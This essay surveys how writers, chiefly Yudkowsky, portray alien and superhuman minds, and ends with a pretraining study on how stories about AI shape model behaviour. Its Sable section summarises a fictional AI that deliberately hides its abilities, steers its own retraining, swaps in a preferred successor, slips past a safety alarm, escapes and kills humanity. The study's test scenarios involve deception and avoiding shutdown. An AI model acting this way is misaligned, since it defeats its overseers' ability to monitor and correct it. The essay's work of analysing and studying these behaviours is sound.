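The size of the space of possible minds doesn't show which minds people will build. It doesn't even settle whether a universal claim about minds is true, because a claim can hold in infinitely many cases. For example, no odd number is divisible by four. Whether "all minds want X" is such a claim depends on what counts as a mind, and one commenter complained that Yudkowsky had not defined the word.

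MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reposted the essay for discussion, and a reader called stcredzero asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could invent in the near term. This is the more serious objection. Engineers work with the few methods they know, for human purposes, rather than picking a trillion bits at random, and they may well copy the one example of general intelligence they have.

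Yudkowsky (2006) had already given a partial answer in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the task is to choose a particular design whose good effects we have real grounds to expect, rather than to predict what an arbitrary AI would do. On this reading, the size of the space of possible designs is a reason to ask anyone who expects a kind AI what in its design would make it kind. This is a good answer to people who think that any AI must be kind, but it does not help against someone who can explain why the AIs we actually build will resemble us.

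A self-described moral realist offered part of such an explanation in the comments on the persuasion essay. He proposed giving an AI a great deal of knowledge about what humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from. The critic answered that if anybody knew this now, the AI would not be smarter than human. Other code might write it under the influence of real-world data, through steps that began with a programmer but that no person could follow. He was right that we cannot demand a smarter mind's reasoning in advance, but he gave no reason why this process should produce something humans would call right.

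Others have narrowed the claim to rational minds, arguing that a successful project would produce one and that a rational mind is open to persuasion. The usual reply is that evidence can correct beliefs about the effects of actions, but a goal isn't such a belief. As in 2001, the case for expecting alien motives in AI depends on how people build the machines, and the very large number adds little to it.

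### Aliens on film and in print

In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain why people keep imagining human minds anyway. The title is science-fiction fans' term for aliens who think like us, whatever they look like, such as a creature of pure crystal who thinks like a late-twentieth-century English speaker. Yudkowsky found the Americans in *Psycho* (1960) considerably more alien than most of the aliens he saw on screen.

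Yudkowsky argued that people predict one another by imitation. Nobody understands a brain well enough to calculate what it will do, so we give our own brain a rough copy of the other person's beliefs and feelings and see how it responds. This "empathic inference" works tolerably well between humans, but it fails on a mind with different emotions because we have only our own to imitate with. We also tend not to notice the failure. For example, artists drew aliens carrying off girls in torn dresses without thinking about alien biology. They found the girls attractive and took this to be a fact about the girls rather than about themselves.

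Yudkowsky admitted that he could write about aliens with different emotions but that neither he nor his readers would be able to feel those emotions. He said we shouldn't pity aliens who have no sense of humour, because we have never "antled", an invented word for something humans don't experience. He suggested that writers learn to see their own culture as a special case by studying history or, better, by living somewhere very different, which he had not done himself. His model was Jack Vance, whose humans from other cultures are stranger than most writers' aliens. He gave writers no credit for conveniently incomprehensible aliens who do whatever the plot requires.

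Some readers defended the writers. One recalled that the makers of *Babylon 5* had planned a male alien with female features, played by a woman, and dropped the idea because everyone hated it. Another thought the best anyone could hope to write was a "hypothetical human" who differs from us in one or two respects, like the three-sexed aliens of *The Gods Themselves*. After a repost of the essay (MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*), a reader called OrphanWilde objected that *Star Trek* tells stories about humanity and was never trying to show how alien contact would go. This is a fair defence of *Star Trek* as drama, but people also use such stories to think about the real future.

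Yudkowsky had written about that habit a year earlier, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They asked "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if the war had really happened on another planet, even though they did not believe the films.

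Stories are poor evidence partly because an author has to choose one version of events. Yudkowsky imagined a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. Nobody could read a novel written like that, so authors pick one version and add details that nothing supports. He also asked readers to suppose that a scenario as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, is one possibility among 2^100. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow the possibilities to four, and only two more to pick one. People who start by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped nearly all of the work of narrowing the possibilities. They also end up asking who would win the war instead of which of many possible minds somebody is going to build.

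Yudkowsky had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge did not expect much from brain–computer interfaces, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the man did not exist. Vinge's choice was at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected. Yudkowsky's own thought experiments need the same care. The one about an AI that gets punched helps us conceive of a mind with no urge to retaliate, but it is no better than *The Terminator* as evidence of what real machines will do.

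### *Three Worlds Collide*

The following year, Yudkowsky (2009) tried to write real aliens himself in the novella *Three Worlds Collide*. He wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which explains moral judgments as part of the natural world. In the story, a human ship meets two alien species at once, and each has a morality that follows from how it evolved.

The Babyeaters are crystalline and insect-like. Their ancestors had far more young than a group could feed, and the groups survived by eating most of them. A parent who spared its own young was cheating everyone else, so the species came to see eating babies as the heart of being good. The babies are conscious, and they suffer. The idea resembles an example Yudkowsky had used against biologists who expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding for the good of the group. He reported that when Michael Wade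 selected beetles for small populations, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae. (At least one reader who checked the paper he cited could not find that result in it.)

In the Super Happy People, a single chemical system carries both heredity and thought, so they mate and communicate in the same act. They share one another's feelings, have eliminated their own pain and cannot tolerate anyone else's. They are much more powerful than humanity, and they propose to alter all three species, themselves included, so that humans no longer suffer and the babies that get eaten are not conscious.

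Both species pass the test Yudkowsky set in 1998, since he could explain to a blank-slate AI where their oddest traits came from. But they still think much like us. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called the Babyeaters' civilization peaceful, scientific and "undeniably moral", and they reason, cooperate and condemn cheats much as humans do. Their conscience is close to a human one, except for one horrifying rule. The Super Happy People feel pity and offer compromises. Some of this similarity is plausible, because social animals that evolved should have more in common with us than a designed machine would. But it is also necessary for the plot, since three species cannot negotiate unless each understands what the others are offering.

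Yudkowsky wrote two endings to *Three Worlds Collide*. In the "Normal Ending" the Super Happy People change humanity, and in the "True Ending" the crew stop them, but billions of humans die. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the Normal Ending is better, which undermines what Yudkowsky intended. This reaction also suggests that the Super Happy People are not very alien, because many readers already shared their wish to end suffering.

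## 2010 to 2026: writing smarter characters, and the test of real AI systems

The aliens of *Three Worlds Collide* have different values from humans, but readers can easily follow their reasoning. Writing a character who thinks better than the author is a separate problem. Yudkowsky had been practicing it since 2010 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan novel whose hero approaches magic as a scientist would. He set out his methods in the "Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters", a series of Tumblr posts for fiction writers. katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, recommended it to LessWrong's readers on 30 December, describing it as recently finished. A commenter there reported that Wildbow, who wrote the web serial *Worm*, had apparently looked at the guide and replied that he just did what felt natural.

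### Puzzles the reader could solve

Yudkowsky calls this kind of writing rationalist fiction. The Alignment Forum describes it as a genre in which characters solve problems by thinking and the reader has a fair chance of solving them first. Sherlock Holmes doesn't qualify, because he explains his reasoning only afterwards. Yudkowsky complained in his essay *Rationalist Fiction* that readers can't imitate Holmes, because Holmes has no reproducible method.

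A blogger condensed the guide into five rules in *On rationalist fiction* (2015), extending some of them along the way:

- Even minor characters, who have "Level 1" intelligence, act in their own interest unless they have a lasting reason not to. If the plot needs a man to lose his temper, an earlier scene should show him losing it.
- The reader learns about a tool, or a law of the story's world, before it solves a problem. An unknown force can't turn up at the climax and kill half the cast.
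- Technobabble and bow ties don't make a character clever. For a "Level 2" character, the author has to put more work into planning the thoughts.
- Both sides of the conflict should have a case that an intelligent person could hold.
- When a main character makes an important decision, the author goes through the reasoning.

Most of this advice is about clever humans. A character who solves a puzzle that the reader could have solved first can't be much smarter than the reader, and the same problem arises when an author goes through a superintelligence's reasoning step by step. The rules about tools and stereotypes apply better to AI characters. If an AI wins with a technology nobody has mentioned, the author seems to be cheating. A flat voice doesn't show that a machine is intelligent, just as a bow tie doesn't show that a person is.

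The rule about conflict is harder to apply. The blogger adds that fights over resources are realistic but dull, because they have no intellectual basis. But a superintelligence that wants our atoms for something else is fighting over resources. It may have no opinion about humans that anyone could argue with, so an author who gives it a good speech for its side has probably made it more human.

The blogger also objected to the guide, arguing that a story in which everyone is always rational is unrealistic, because people need food, time and freedom from stress to think clearly. Such a story may also become a predictable game. Neither objection is much of a problem for a superintelligent character, because a machine doesn't get hungry and readers can predict the best move only if they can find it.

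### Ways to cheat Vinge's Law

Yudkowsky's version of Vinge's warning about supermen is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. According to *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, the guide offers three "sneaky artifices" for getting around this limit a little.

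An author can plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters. For example, an author might take several weeks to work out that a prisoner could escape with a magnet, then add a magnet to chapter two so that the prisoner seems to think of the escape in a minute in chapter ten. The author can also choose only puzzles the character can solve, so that the character appears able to handle whatever comes up. Finally, the author can make a good idea work, whereas many ideas that seem excellent fail in real life.

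Yudkowsky warned that writers "cannot get something for nothing" this way. He thought Hollywood's geniuses were unconvincing because their writers had tried to create them without any mental effort.

The first two methods mostly make a character think faster. Arbital credits the science-fiction writer Larry Niven with observing that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhuman intelligence is still very hard to write. This is Vinge's weak superhumanity again, since the author had all of the character's ideas first.

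An author can come somewhat closer to depicting a smarter-than-human mind by decreeing that the character's plans succeed. No human planner is right every time, so a mind whose plans never fail is more than human even if each plan is ordinary. But the author loses some of the reader's trust, because a character whose plans always work may just look lucky.

### Predicting the win without the moves

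The nonfiction counterpart of Vinge's Law is more encouraging. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So when its programmers built something that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

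You can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital's example is a chess game against Deep Blue in which you write down, at each turn, the probability that it will make each legal move. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5 percent. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both players' moves at each turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

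You would also react differently to a surprising move from each player. When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the random draw has probably produced a bad one, and you expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes one, it has rated that move above the one you thought best, so you have probably missed something, and your position is worse than you believed.

Novelists can use this by showing a greater mind doing something baffling and then having the other characters find out, too late, what it was for. They still have to explain how the act leads to victory. If it does so only because the author says so, the character is no smarter than RandomBlue and wins because the author controls the plot, much like the conveniently incomprehensible aliens that Yudkowsky had criticized in 2008.

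A writer doesn't always have to reveal a character's goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine could recognize its metal pipes and superconducting cables as good ways to move things and power, and conclude that its makers were very intelligent, without knowing what the machine was for. On this account, unlike Yudkowsky's 1996 one, we can know quite a lot about minds smarter than ours, though not exactly what they will do.

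Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the winner, however. Deep Blue was also trying to win in 1996, but Arbital's *Deep Blue* records that Kasparov beat it 4–2 that year before losing the rematch in 1997. Predicting a machine's victory also requires reasons to think that it is the stronger player and that a stronger player can win from that position. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, greater intelligence gives no advantage.

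A seed AI faces the same uncertainty. An agent that builds its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. This rule is called *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital.

### How Sable thinks

Yudkowsky returned to portraying a superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that superhuman AI will kill everyone unless people stop developing it. The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable kills off humanity with an engineered cancer, starting with AI researchers.

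The video channel AI in Context retold the story in a forty-minute film. Its companion document, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets passages from the book beside the film's changes. In the book, Sable talks in English but mostly reasons in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers. It runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, each producing a hundred vectors a second, for a total of more than a trillion vectors. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think them all. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chips to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people talking.

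These figures show how much Sable thinks, but a person with fourteen thousand years would also think a great deal. To show a difference in kind, Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable's language. As Sable accumulates thoughts about how to think, its ideas move as far from their starting point as science is from folk theory, so an alarm that Galvanic tested on earlier models fails to go off. Using the method of the chess example, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the reader that this language exists and show its effect on the alarm without quoting any of it.

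Sable's plans, on the other hand, are easy to follow, and a clever human prisoner might make similar ones. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still open when the book came out, but it holds back because success would attract attention. It knows Galvanic will retrain it the next day on its answers, so it repeats thoughts it wants future versions to have. When Galvanic makes a smaller model from it, Sable breaks in and substitutes the version it prefers.

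Sable's motives are less human than its methods. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training has strengthened Sable's tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently, and it works out that it could accomplish more if it escaped. It needs no resentment to reach that conclusion. It also makes narrower copies of itself, "lobotomized so as to follow orders", and puts one to work on biomedicine. Few human villains would do that to themselves. Sable passes Yudkowsky's 1998 blank-slate test better than most machines in fiction.

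The film's Sable is closer to a present-day language model. It reasons in tokens (words and pieces of words), runs as many separate copies, and deliberately retrains itself. AI in Context wanted to keep the story simple and to show that a dangerous situation could arise without a major breakthrough in design.

### What the story is evidence for

Yudkowsky and Soares make modest claims for the plot. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, they say they chose it because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set the story in the near future to avoid inventing technologies that would distract readers, and they say their case rests on the arguments in the book's first part. They expect the real future to be so strange that an accurate account would be hard to believe, which makes their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

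They also slowed the story down. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the book could then have skipped from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9. They thought readers would find that less believable, so they stayed mostly within Vinge's Law, which is partly why Sable's plans are intelligible.

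They are more confident in the ending, which a summary on the If Anyone Builds It site describes as their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible. As in the chess argument, they say that nobody can predict which route the future will take, but nearly all the routes end in the same place. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, and note that people feel the danger more when they picture it vividly.

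In 2007 Yudkowsky had warned against this effect of vivid stories. A hundred stories with the same ending would show that their writers believed in the ending. To predict the result of a chess game, we need to know which player is stronger and what that player wants, and we can't learn either of these things about real AI from stories about Sable, however many we read. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write detailed scenarios of their own, and expect the ones that end well to make the AI too easy to align or too weak. The exercise is useful, but whether an AI is "too" easy to align depends on the arguments in the first part of the book.

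Critics made a similar complaint about the book as a whole. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, says the book offers vague theory illustrated with parables instead of the evidence its writers expected. The Spectator's reviewer called the argument urgent but poorly developed. These objections count against treating the Sable story as proof, which Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to do, but they don't by themselves refute the arguments the story illustrates.

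A critic in the LessWrong debate *Contra Collier on IABIED* objects that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with both the ability and the desire to escape and take over. If real systems improve gradually, their developers can learn from the failures of weaker ones, and the story leaves out most of that period. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a gradual path, in which AI spreads through the economy until, one ordinary day, coordinated AIs would succeed if they tried to push humanity aside. A story about that path would have answered the critic better than the one they wrote. The critic also says the book argues that present safety techniques *will* fail, when its case supports only the claim that they might. A story is better suited to supporting the weaker claim.

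### Machines that learned from human writing

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that human drives would not appear in source code by themselves. But a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people with those drives, and nobody writes the model's motives into its code. His principle that every human trait in an AI needs a cause still holds, but the cause may now be human writing, a possibility he had acknowledged in a footnote.

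The best reason to apply human psychology to these systems comes from the persona selection model, which the essay *LLMs roleplay characters* describes. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text by all sorts of people. Later training teaches it that a single character, the Assistant, produces everything it writes. If this is right, we can predict the language model's behavior by asking what such a character would do, using the same empathy that helps humans predict each other tolerably well.

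But the Assistant is an odd character. It has to be cheerful, refuse certain requests and declare that it is an AI, and perhaps that it has no feelings. According to the same essay, most laboratories put little work into making these traits fit together and left the model to infer what kind of character would have them all. No human has had that life, so our intuitions about people may fail where the role is strangest. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of GenAI Requires Understanding the Impact of Anthropomorphic AI*, add that talking about computers in human terms changes how people understand and use them. They note that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was already complaining in 1985 that this harmed his field.

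### An experiment with stories about AI

If a model learns what an AI assistant is like from text, then text about AI should affect how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most material about AI, including evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents about AIs facing a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AIs misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well. The documents included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

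The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good option and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one, taken from the forecast story *AI 2027*, the model designs its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own, much as Sable does. Thousands of the synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers left the other 1,503 without matching documents to see whether the effect would spread to them.

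| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. Examples of AI behaving well had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new questions. Extra examples of AI behaving badly did little, perhaps because the ordinary training text already contained plenty. Many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the refusal.

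The difference remained after Tice and colleagues further trained all four models, in the same way, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one with good examples.

This looks like people learning from role models, and it is good evidence for treating a language model as a character. Other results fit human psychology less well. After later training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, though bad examples added late in training had a lasting effect. They also averaged every score over eight versions of the prompt, because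 models can be sensitive to details such as whether the prompt ends in "Answer:" or "Response:". Thinking of the Assistant as a person helps predict which choices it will favour, but is a poor guide to how further training will change them.

The models were small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, not on acting in the world. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to check for chance variation, and they did not try the reasoning-focused training that leading laboratories use. Adding the good examples also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The filter removed research and news along with fiction, and the synthetic documents also mixed them, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of a novel about AI from that of a technical paper.
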